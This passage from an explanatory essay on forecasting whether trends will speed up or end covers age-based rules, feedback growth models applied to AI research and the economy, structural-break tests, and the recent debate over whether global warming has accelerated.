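and his 22 percent comes from a = 1. With that value the median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. His statement that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has would require a = 2 if "average" means the mean. The chance of an end within two years would then be 40 percent.

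The same 40 percent results if the chance that people ask about a trend rises in proportion to how much of its life has passed. This is plausible because a quantity attracts more attention as it grows. For example, few people in 2019 were discussing how long AI progress would last.

| Assumption about the trend | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|
| Began in 2017, a = 1 | 18% |
| Began in 2019, a = 1 (Alexander's figure) | 22% |
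| Same risk every year, seven more years on average | 25% |
| Began in 2019, a = 2 | 40% |
| Began in 2024, a = 1 | 50% |

The third row uses the assumption behind the damped trend, that the risk of the trend ending stays the same however old it is. This makes little difference over two years but a lot over twenty. If the yearly risk stays constant at the level that gives a 22 percent chance of ending within two years, the trend has an 8 percent chance of lasting another twenty. Under the age rule, the chance is 26 percent, because each year the trend survives lowers its estimated risk of ending.

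The two approaches are compatible if each trend has a constant risk of ending that the forecaster doesn't know. A trend that has lasted a long time then probably has a low risk. But age is only indirect evidence of that risk, and the histories of similar trends could provide a better estimate. The rule also fails for anything that wears out or approaches a fixed limit, because the risk then rises with age.

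Famous cases offer evidence both for and against the rule. The fast fall in DNA sequencing costs was two years old in October 2009. Under the rule, it had an even chance of lasting two more years, and it lasted almost exactly that long. World population growth had been accelerating for centuries by 1960, but the acceleration ended within a few years. A fair test would pick random dates in a large set of trends and check whether half of the trends lasted at least as long after those dates as they had before.

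The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down, only how soon it will change shape. The 22 percent is therefore the probability that AI progress will do either within two years. To divide it between the two, forecasters need other evidence, such as how often comparable trends have sped up.

### Why "every exponential ends" does not give a date

No exponential trend in a physical quantity lasts forever, and a forecast that runs far enough ahead has to allow for this. People often raise this fact as an objection to extending an exponential, but it doesn't help predict when the trend will end. It was as true of solar power in 2009 as in 2017, and it is equally compatible with an end next year and an end in fifty years.

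To estimate when exponential growth will end, a forecaster needs to know roughly where the limit is. If a quantity doubles every year and cannot exceed a thousand times its present level, exponential growth has to stop within ten years, though it could stop much sooner. If the limit might instead be a million times the present level, the latest possible date moves to twenty years from now.

People who draw an S-curve to show that growth must end often put the present near its midpoint. That is a much stronger claim, because it means the quantity will at most double again. Fitting the curve to the data doesn't solve this problem, since early fits usually put the ceiling too low. A forecaster who had placed solar power at the midpoint of its curve in 2009 would have predicted a ceiling of 46 GW, which the world passed in 2011.

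## When a mechanism justifies expecting acceleration

The default forecasts use only a series' past values, so they cannot predict a change that has not yet affected those values. A forecaster who understands what causes the trend sometimes can. For example, the new DNA sequencing machines were on sale before the cost figures showed any change. A causal explanation also gives forecasters conditions they can check one at a time, such as whether the machines work and whether laboratories are buying them.

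However, people can think up a mechanism for almost any forecast, and many real mechanisms are too weak to speed anything up.

### Causal forces

Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, proposed a simple way to combine causal knowledge with a trend. The forecaster decides which way the known causes push a series overall:

- Growth forces push it up, whatever it has done lately. Sales of a product are an example if the market is favourable and the firm is trying to sell more.
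- Decay forces push it down, as efficiency gains do to the cost of making a technical product.
- Supporting forces push it further in the direction it is already moving. House prices may behave this way.
- Opposing forces push it back. Firms build up stocks that are too low and run down stocks that are too high.
- Regressing forces pull it towards an average, such as a baseball player's lifetime batting average.

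Under their rule, forecasters don't extrapolate a trend that runs against the causal forces. If sales dip while causal forces are pushing them up, the forecaster assumes sales will stay at their current level instead of continuing to fall.

Armstrong and Collopy tested the rule on yearly series from the first M competition and on four other data sets. The table gives median percentage errors for only the cases where the trend ran against the forces.

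| Data | Short range, trend extended | Short range, no change | Long range, trend extended | Long range, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M competition | 8.3 | 6.8 | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Product sales | 9.3 | 7.6 | 28.1 | 18.0 |
| Economic and demographic series | 5.5 | 4.4 | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Epidemics in China | 27.7 | 25.0 | 133.0 | 71.8 |
| US Navy personnel | 4.0 | 3.2 | 20.1 | 12.8 |

Ignoring the trend reduced the error in every row. The Navy row is weak evidence for the rule, because Armstrong and Collopy had no details about those series and treated every trend in them as contrary. The M competition row is based on only 20 series.

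Causal knowledge helped only when it was clear. In 79 series where the two authors agreed on the causal forces and felt sure of them, adding the forces to a larger set of forecasting rules cut the six-year error by 14 percent. In 25 unclear cases, it made the error slightly larger. *Rule-Based Forecasting*, by Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, describes the same pattern across several studies. With good knowledge, a strong trend and a long horizon, the rules' errors were a third smaller than those from an average of standard methods. Without those conditions, the rules neither helped nor hurt.

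When several forces act on one series, the forecaster can split the series into components. French inventories, for instance, equal national output times the ratio of inventories to output. Growth forces act on output, while opposing forces act on the ratio. *Decomposition by Causal Forces* (Armstrong, 2005) found that splitting more than halved the error for nine series that at least partly met the conditions for it, and made little difference for three that did not.

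This evidence supports using causal knowledge to dampen a forecast trend. In this scheme, a growth force leaves the slope of an upward trend unchanged. None of the 79 clear series had supporting forces, the category closest to growth that feeds on itself. A mechanism justifies a steeper forecast only if it implies the size of the change as well as its direction.

### When feedback speeds growth up

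The mechanism that people most often propose for acceleration is feedback, in which a technology helps to improve itself. Let A be the level of the technology and R the research effort that goes into it. A standard model from growth economics gives the growth rate as

g = (1/A)·dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles progress, while a lower value means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. With effort fixed, doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The constant c sets the overall pace.

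Now suppose that effort rises in proportion to the technology. Replacing R with A gives

g ∝ A^(λ−β).

The growth rate therefore rises only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, the growth rate falls, even though the technology still contributes to its own improvement.

The table shows how long each doubling takes, in years, when growth starts at 10 percent a year.

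| Doubling | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 23.4 |

In the left-hand column, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after 20 years. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Under the 10 percent rule in the AI 2027 timelines model, λ exceeds β by only 0.15, so a modest error in either exponent could turn the acceleration into a slowdown.

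The constant c does not appear in the condition, so a better-funded or cleverer research field can progress faster at every level without having stronger feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics, that compares the strength of feedback with the rising difficulty of progress. Progress can be rapid while the number is below the threshold, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees acceleration. For example, with a gap of 0.15, growth that starts at 10 percent a year takes more than six years to reach 11 percent.

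A limited input can also stop the feedback. In the accelerating case from the table, suppose research requires a fixed input, such as land or laboratory space, that can support at most four times the present effort. Growth rises from 10 to 20 percent over ten years, by which time A has quadrupled and effort has reached its limit. A keeps rising after that, but effort stays constant and rising difficulty slows growth. By year 20, growth is back to 10 percent and A is 16 times its starting level. Steady growth would have multiplied A by 7.4, so the speed-up was large, but without the limit the formula gives an infinite A in that same year. If the input could support 16 times the present effort, growth would peak at 40 percent.

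### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used a feedback loop of this kind to explain why human population had grown ever faster for most of history. Any person may have an idea that everyone else can use, so more people produce more ideas. Better technology then produces more food, and population rises as long as the extra food leads to more surviving children instead of higher living standards. In the simplest version, R is the population, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, much as in the 1960 population fit.

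Kremer also looked for evidence outside the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans crossed the oceans, and the smallest least, which is what happened. The comparison can't prove the theory, because it covers only four regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, but a different ranking would have contradicted it.

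The loop requires higher output to increase the population, which it no longer does. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes labour, capital and technology as "accumulable" over the past 10,000 years, meaning that higher output increased the stock of all three. During the demographic transition, when birth and death rates fell from high to low, richer families began having fewer children. Higher output still paid for more machines and research, but it no longer led to more people. Davidson argues that this explains why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, after thousands of years in which the growth of world output had sped up.

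The feedback model gives the same result. If effort grows at its own steady rate n, whatever happens to the technology, then the growth rate of A settles where the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty:

g = λn/β.

If λ = 1, β = 2 and effort keeps growing 4 percent a year, technology grows 2 percent a year. Acceleration stops if effort no longer responds to A, even if λ and β stay the same.

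A forecaster in 1960 could have checked whether rising incomes still led to higher birth rates. Birth rates in Europe and North America had been falling since the nineteenth century as incomes rose, although the baby boom after the Second World War obscured the pattern. Kremer's account also fits the end of the acceleration, but he published it about thirty years after population growth peaked.

### Ideas that get harder to find

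A forecaster can also use the formula g = λn/β to estimate from history whether the feedback condition, λ > β, holds. If technology and effort have both grown steadily, λ/β is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so the condition holds if technology has grown faster than effort.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. They found that steady progress took more and more researchers in nearly every case. Doubling the density of computer chips, which the industry did about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

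The findings for chips and for the whole economy have different implications for acceleration, though people often cite both as evidence against it. Over about 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so λ/β is about 5, meaning that difficulty rose slowly compared with the gains. Chip progress would have accelerated if each doubling of density had by itself raised research effort by more than about 14 percent. For the whole economy, research effort doubles every 13 years, which is growth of 5.3 percent a year. If technology improves by 1 to 2 percent a year, λ/β is only 0.2 to 0.4, and progress would slow even if each doubling of technology also doubled research effort.

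Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero. This rules out acceleration with a fixed number of researchers, but not acceleration through feedback, which depends on how strongly better technology increases research effort. In most fields this effect is weak, because a better chip or seed can do little of the research itself.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI is an unusual case because the product can do some of the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it need not follow, because even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

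Their model follows a loop with three links. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They measure algorithms by efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. Progress keeps speeding up without any outside help if

(λ/β) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

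Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. To put numbers in, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so λ/β is about 1.
2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, judging by how scores rise with training computation.
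3. The condition then holds if one extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. At that rate, an AI system built with algorithms twice as efficient would roughly double research effort.

They then compare this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. Reaching 15 percent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

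Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Their inputs are uncertain enough that this conclusion could be wrong. The threshold for sustaining an acceleration depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cite several estimates of that rate. The table varies the rate and keeps their other figures unchanged.

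| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is correct and inputs only tripled, 9 percent a point was already enough to meet the threshold. But inputs may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

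The 9 percent figure is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, which is one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of the inputs and the others stay the same, making people four times as productive raises research effort by 59 percent, or about 3 percent a point. But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the rate has risen recently. If people's productivity had doubled over the last four points, the recent rate for their work would be 19 percent a point.

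In a note from METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration a very loose first draft. They say they are least certain about the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calibration also predates METR's November 2026 estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed on well-specified tasks.

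The calculation leaves out the revenue from AI systems. More capable systems earn more, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next systems more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop along with feedback between different fields of research. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. That date is as sensitive to the parameters as the date in any other hyperbolic forecast, and the simulation assumes full automation of software research.

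### The dispute over computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold but the supply of chips for experiments does not, most of the researchers may have to wait to run theirs. OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research computing power on experiments and other work outside final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

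How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much total research effort grows when the number of researchers, whether people or AI systems, rises while computing power stays fixed. Researchers and computing power start out equally important.

| Researchers multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
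|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort, and the feedback soon fades. If it is 2, a thousandfold increase in researchers raises research effort 266-fold.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this number in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Both later co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. Four companies over ten years provide little data, and nobody has seen what a lab does with a thousand times as many researchers.

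People who expect a bottleneck can point to the history of AI algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues, cited in Cunningham's paper, estimate that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas pay off only at large scale, an automated researcher can't fully test or use them at small scale. In the extreme case, progress in algorithms stops helping until someone builds more computing power.

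People who doubt the bottleneck argue that labs had good reason to look for ideas that exploited computing power while it was growing rapidly, and that they might find other ideas if it stopped growing. Better researchers may also choose better experiments and learn more from each one. Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over research tasks fast enough.

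Computing power is also growing, with the world's stock of AI chips increasing about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort could grow no faster than that, progress could stay rapid but could not keep accelerating. A shortage of electricity or capital would lower the limit, and so could local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

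Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the matter with an experiment in which a lab gives randomly chosen teams more people or more computing power and compares their progress. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

AI could also speed up only the easy parts of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the high ones for people. The robot saves a lot of work at first, but a second robot of the same height adds little. The gains are similarly limited if two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by 82 percent, and making it infinitely efficient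 only doubles it. Efficiency would grow quickly for a while, then return to the pace of the slower process.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

A mechanism can also predict changes in other data while the main series still looks steady. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) used this idea to test whether information technology was about to make economic growth explode. In its model, computers and software keep improving while the supply of labour stays fixed. As in the dispute over experiments, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution. Scarce labour holds the economy back if the elasticity is below 1. If it is above 1, growth speeds up because capital, which the economy can produce, takes over a growing share of production from labour, which it can't.

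The speed-up can take a long time to become visible. In one simulation, with capital improving 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth took about 70 years to go off the chart. Nordhaus therefore looked for six earlier signs:

| What the mechanism predicts | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital can replace labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear |
| Productivity growth rises | No |
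| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Yes, slowly |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | No |

Extending the two slow rises put the singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year, about a century or more away. That date is the weakest part of the exercise because it assumes present trends will continue, while the theory, if right, implies they would speed up. The tests gave better evidence that an explosion was not already under way.

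Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a similar set of 12 indicators for the United States every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. On 1 July 2026 it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence, six as neutral and none as evidence against it. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

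In the July version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, both strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, come from trends that were already rising before modern AI. The lab compares each indicator with its fitted level in 2010, so an old trend counts as evidence if it just continues. A rating of mild or better requires a value in the top fifth of the expected range, so about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would get one by chance even if nothing were happening. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth, which would show an acceleration most directly, were rated neutral. Only the rating for interest rates had changed since an earlier version, from neutral to mild.

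The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because its researchers think the ratio could rise early in a transformation and fall later. Forecasters can't test a mechanism with a measure that could move in either direction if the mechanism were operating.

Even a real rise in productivity can be hard to trace to its cause. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that American productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent. He attributes the rise to AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* offers other explanations. Tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment removed many workers from low-productivity jobs, which raises the average even if nobody works more efficiently. To separate these causes, economists need to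 know how many people use AI, how intensively they use it and how much it improves each task. By November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but those figures don't measure how intensively they used it or how much it improved their work.

### Questions to ask about a proposed mechanism

**Has anyone measured each link?** A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so their errors multiply. If three links are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about two. A loop with an estimated strength of 0.7 could then be on either side of the threshold. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most data on the automation of AI research come from tests of AI systems, which may not reflect how much AI speeds up real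 research. It recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ and how much of the research budget goes to computing power instead of people.

**Is the effect already visible on a small scale?** A mechanism that will transform a whole field should usually have worked somewhere already. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers such evidence, including an eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer adds per day. But code is only an input to research. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive, a much smaller gain. A forecaster should therefore also check whether the algorithms themselves are improving faster.

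Anyone who proposes a feedback loop should be able to name the input that will run short first and say how much room is left. People who claim that nothing would stop the loop usually haven't looked for a limit. If a piece of software already runs at 50 percent of the hardware's maximum speed, for example, AI can at most double its speed. A more distant limit may leave room for all the forecast growth.

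A mechanism is better grounds for expecting acceleration if it has predicted something in advance, because a forecaster explaining an acceleration or a slowdown afterwards can choose the mechanism to fit. Cunningham's threshold can be used to test a mechanism this way. Before adopting a new AI model, a lab could publish the rise in research output it expects per index point and the effect it expects on later algorithmic progress, then compare both predictions with the next year's results. If research output rises by more than the threshold but algorithms improve no faster, some other part of the loop is weaker than the lab thought.

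## Testing whether a trend has already changed

A mechanism can give forecasters good reason to expect a change, but they also need to know whether the change has already begun. Statisticians have standard tests for a break, a date at which a series moves to a new level or growth rate.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

Suppose a forecaster suspects, before looking at the data, that growth changed at date τ, perhaps because a new machine went on sale then. The simplest test fits two slopes that meet at τ to the logarithm of the series:

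ln x(t) = a + g·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + error.

Let the growth rate be g before date τ and g + d afterwards. To test whether the rate changed, the forecaster divides the estimate of d by its standard error. If the rate didn't change and the series is long, this ratio falls outside ±1.96 only 5 percent of the time, so by convention a ratio outside that range counts as a significant break.

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a more general version. It compares one regression for the whole series with separate regressions for the two parts:

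F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/k] / [RSS₂/(n − 2k)],

where RSS₁ is the sum of squared misses of the single regression, RSS₂ is the total for the two separate ones, n is the number of readings and k is the number of coefficients in each regression. If only one coefficient can change, the F statistic is the square of the ratio above, and its threshold is 1.96², or 3.84.

The two-slope test assumes that errors scatter around a line. In many series, shocks accumulate instead, as in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs. The forecaster should then compare average yearly growth before and after τ. Forecasters often can't tell which case applies. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review tests designed to work in both.

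### Why searching for the date raises the threshold

People usually choose the date to test for a break after seeing a bend in the chart. If the trend hasn't changed, they are testing the date where chance produced the largest bend. In a long series with constant average growth, the largest F statistic in the middle 70 percent of dates exceeds 3.84 about 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a single date chosen in advance.

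Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 testing every candidate date for a change and keeping the largest test statistic. Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large that maximum gets by chance. The table uses the corrected 5 percent thresholds from Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

| Dates searched | One coefficient can change | The same, in standard errors | Two coefficients can change |
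|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 3.79 | 1.95 | 5.97 |
| Middle 40 percent | 7.47 | 2.73 | 10.34 |
| Middle 70 percent | 8.68 | 2.95 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90 percent | 9.71 | 3.12 | 12.80 |

(Andrews obtained these values by simulation, so the first is slightly below the exact 3.84.)

In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends searching for a break only in the middle 70 percent of the record, because a date near either end leaves too few readings on one side. In a 20-year record, this excludes the last three years, which are often the period people are asking about.

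Tests for a change in a trend line's slope need their own thresholds, as do tests on short series. Researchers usually find these thresholds by simulating thousands of series with the same noise but no break, then taking the value that each series' largest test statistic exceeds only 5 percent of the time.

A series may also have several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method considers every way of dividing the series into a given number of segments and picks the one with the smallest total squared error. This is feasible because the same segments recur in many divisions, so each needs to be fitted only once. A hundred yearly readings contain only 5,050 possible segments, although there are about 71 million ways to place five breaks among them. To choose the number of breaks, Casini and Perron recommend first testing whether the series has any, allowing for up to a set maximum, usually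 five. If the test finds evidence of a break, the researcher checks whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would.

Tests for a single break can miss a change that later reverses, like the temporary speed-up in the fall of DNA sequencing costs.

### How long a change takes to show

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change that is really there. For two slopes that meet at a known date, with independent errors, the standard error of the change in slope is roughly

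σ·√3·(1/a + 1/b)^(3/2),

where σ is the typical error and a and b are the numbers of readings before and after the change. When b is small, each extra reading helps a great deal.

In the table's base case, a series has grown 10 percent a year for 20 years, with yearly readings that are typically off by 10 percent, and its growth rate then rises to 15 percent. The table shows how many more years the forecaster needs for an even chance of detecting the change. The threshold is 2 standard errors if the date of the change is known and 3 if it is found by searching. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

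| Case | Date known | Date searched for |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rises from 10 to 15 percent | 4 years | 6 years |
| Growth rises only to 12.5 percent | 8 | 12 |
| Errors of 20 percent | 8 | 12 |
| Successive errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 7 | 11 |
| Shocks accumulate, typically 5 percent a year | 5 | 17 |
| Shocks accumulate, typically 10 percent a year | 80 | never |

The forecaster in the first row would need about six years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in trend if its date is known, and eight if the test has to search for the date.

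Correlated errors slow detection because a high reading tends to follow another high reading, so ten readings contain less information than ten independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 between successive errors multiplies the standard error by about √(1.5/0.5), or 1.7, so a test that ignores the correlation will detect breaks that don't exist.

In the last row, forecasters who had to search for the date of the change usually could not detect the change even with unlimited new data. The 20 years before the change give an estimate of the old growth rate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a rise of 5 points is always less than 3 standard errors. The same problem affects forecasts of technology costs such as those of solar modules, whose yearly shocks were even larger.

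### Global warming to 2023

Climate researchers have recently argued over whether global warming has accelerated. Temperature records measure departures from an arbitrary baseline, so proportional growth is meaningless, and acceleration here means a rise in the warming rate, in °C per decade. That rate was close to 0.2 °C for decades after the 1970s. Then 2023 broke the temperature record by a wide margin, and many people concluded that warming had sped up.

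Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, looked for changes in the warming trend in four temperature records, three covering 1850 to 2023 and one covering 1880 to 2023. They fitted straight-line segments, allowed for correlation between successive years and used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose the number of breaks. They found a break in the 1960s or early 1970s in every record and none after that. When they ignored the correlation in the British HadCRUT record, the method also produced breaks around 2000 and 2012.

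They then looked for the most likely recent break in HadCRUT, using the data since 1970:

1. The best candidate was 2012. The warming rate was 0.19 °C per decade up to then and 0.29 °C afterwards, a rise of 53 percent.
2. The standard error of the difference was 0.065 °C per decade, so the rise amounted to 1.53 standard errors.
3. The threshold was 2.01 for a date chosen in advance and 3.11 after a search.

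The rise would therefore have failed the test even if someone had named 2012 beforehand. When the date is chosen by searching the data, the warming rate would have had to rise by 107 percent to pass. With data up to 2040, a rise of 40 percent since 2012 would be enough.

### "No change detected" is not "no change"

Beaulieu and colleagues warned against taking this result as evidence that warming had not accelerated, because the record might be too short, or the change too small, for a test to detect it.

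The paper's own numbers imply that if the warming rate had risen by 53 percent in 2012, the test would have detected the change less than one time in ten. They also give a rough 95 percent range for the change, from a slowdown of 17 percent to a speed-up of about 120 percent, so the data were compatible with both no change and a doubling of the warming rate.

When a test finds no change in a trend, how much a forecaster should update depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a change that has happened. Suppose the forecaster begins with a 50 percent probability that a particular change has happened, and the test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the test has a 10 percent chance of detecting the change, a negative result lowers the probability to 49 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance, a negative result lowers the probability to 10 percent. Anyone who reports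 that a test found no change should therefore also report how large a change it could have detected.

### Removing El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun

A forecaster who can't wait for more data can try to reduce the noise. Much of the yearly variation in temperature has known causes. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raises global temperature for a few months. Large volcanic eruptions lower it, and the Sun's output varies over a cycle of about 11 years.

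In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf removed the effects of El Niño, volcanic dust and sunspots from five temperature records that run to 2024. They drew a smooth curve through each record and measured how departures from it followed indexes of these three factors, each with a delay. They then subtracted the estimated effects, drew a new curve through the adjusted data and repeated the process until the results settled.

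A test for a smoothly rising rate was significant at better than 98 percent confidence in all five adjusted records. A search for a break, which simulated the threshold as Beaulieu and colleagues had, found one in 2013 or 2014 with over 99 percent confidence. But neither test reached 95 percent confidence on the unadjusted data, even with 2024 included. The disagreement with the earlier paper therefore comes mainly from the adjustment, not the extra year.

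The adjustment also raised the estimated increase in HadCRUT's warming rate, from 0.10 °C per decade in the 2024 analysis to 0.16 °C per decade. With the old standard error of 0.065 °C, the larger increase would still have been only 2.5 standard errors, so the reduction in noise was necessary too.

Two very hot years at the end of a record can strongly affect such a test. Without 2023 and 2024, the adjusted NASA and NOAA records still passed at 95 percent confidence, but the other three did not.

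### The replies in 2026

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, accepted the methods as generally sound but noted that the tests treat the adjustment as exact. Nobody knows precisely how much warmth El Niño added in any year, and Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that some of its effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain. Including that uncertainty would weaken the result, though nobody has shown by how much. Lenssen also compared climate models' warming rates for 2000–2012 and 2013–2025. The average rose from 0.18 to 0.30 °C per decade, but rates varied so much between simulations that the two sets overlapped.

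Triacca and Pasini (2026) objected in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series* that Foster and Rahmstorf had not fully allowed for correlation between successive months, including a leftover seasonal pattern. They ran Quandt's test with a more detailed model of the noise. The table shows the warming rates they found in the adjusted data, in °C per decade. The last column shows the p-value for the unadjusted data, which is the probability of a test result at least as strong if there had been no break.

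| Record | Rate before | Rate after | Break | p-value, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 0.17 | 0.36 | April 2013 | 0.07 |
| NOAA | 0.16 | 0.36 | February 2013 | 0.04 |
| HadCRUT | 0.18 | 0.34 | February 2014 | 0.29 |
| Berkeley | 0.18 | 0.36 | February 2014 | 0.20 |
| ERA5 | 0.18 | 0.42 | February 2014 | 0.10 |

In the adjusted data, every break was significant at the 1 percent level. This largely answers the objection about correlation, but not Lenssen's objection, because Triacca and Pasini used the series that Foster and Rahmstorf had already adjusted.

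*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) provides a more independent check. It used data up to 2025, estimated the trend and the effects of El Niño and sunspots in a single step, and tested for a gradually rising rate instead of a break. A single test on the full period found acceleration in all five records.

Vera-Valdés then asked when a researcher who repeated the test every month from 1990 would first have found acceleration. Testing 432 times makes a false detection more likely, so the threshold has to rise, much as it does when searching for a date. After this correction, the main version of the test first detected acceleration in mid-2023 for NOAA, late 2023 for NASA and mid-2024 for ERA5. It never did so for HadCRUT or Berkeley. Without the correction, the three detections would have come six to seven and a half years earlier.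 When Vera-Valdés left out El Niño and the Sun, the test detected no acceleration in any record at any date.

The correction is strict for someone who tests only once, in 2025, for reasons unrelated to recent temperatures. But few people choose when to test that way. Interest in acceleration grew because 2023 and 2024 were very hot, so some correction is fair.

Vera-Valdés also proves that a break test will eventually find a break in a series that only curves upward smoothly, so the break dates in 2013 and 2014 need not mark any event. The assumed shape of the trend matters for forecasts because it affects the estimate of the current warming rate. That estimate is 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade with the break model and 0.25 to 0.32 °C with the two simplest curves. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* cites two other estimates of 0.27 °C.

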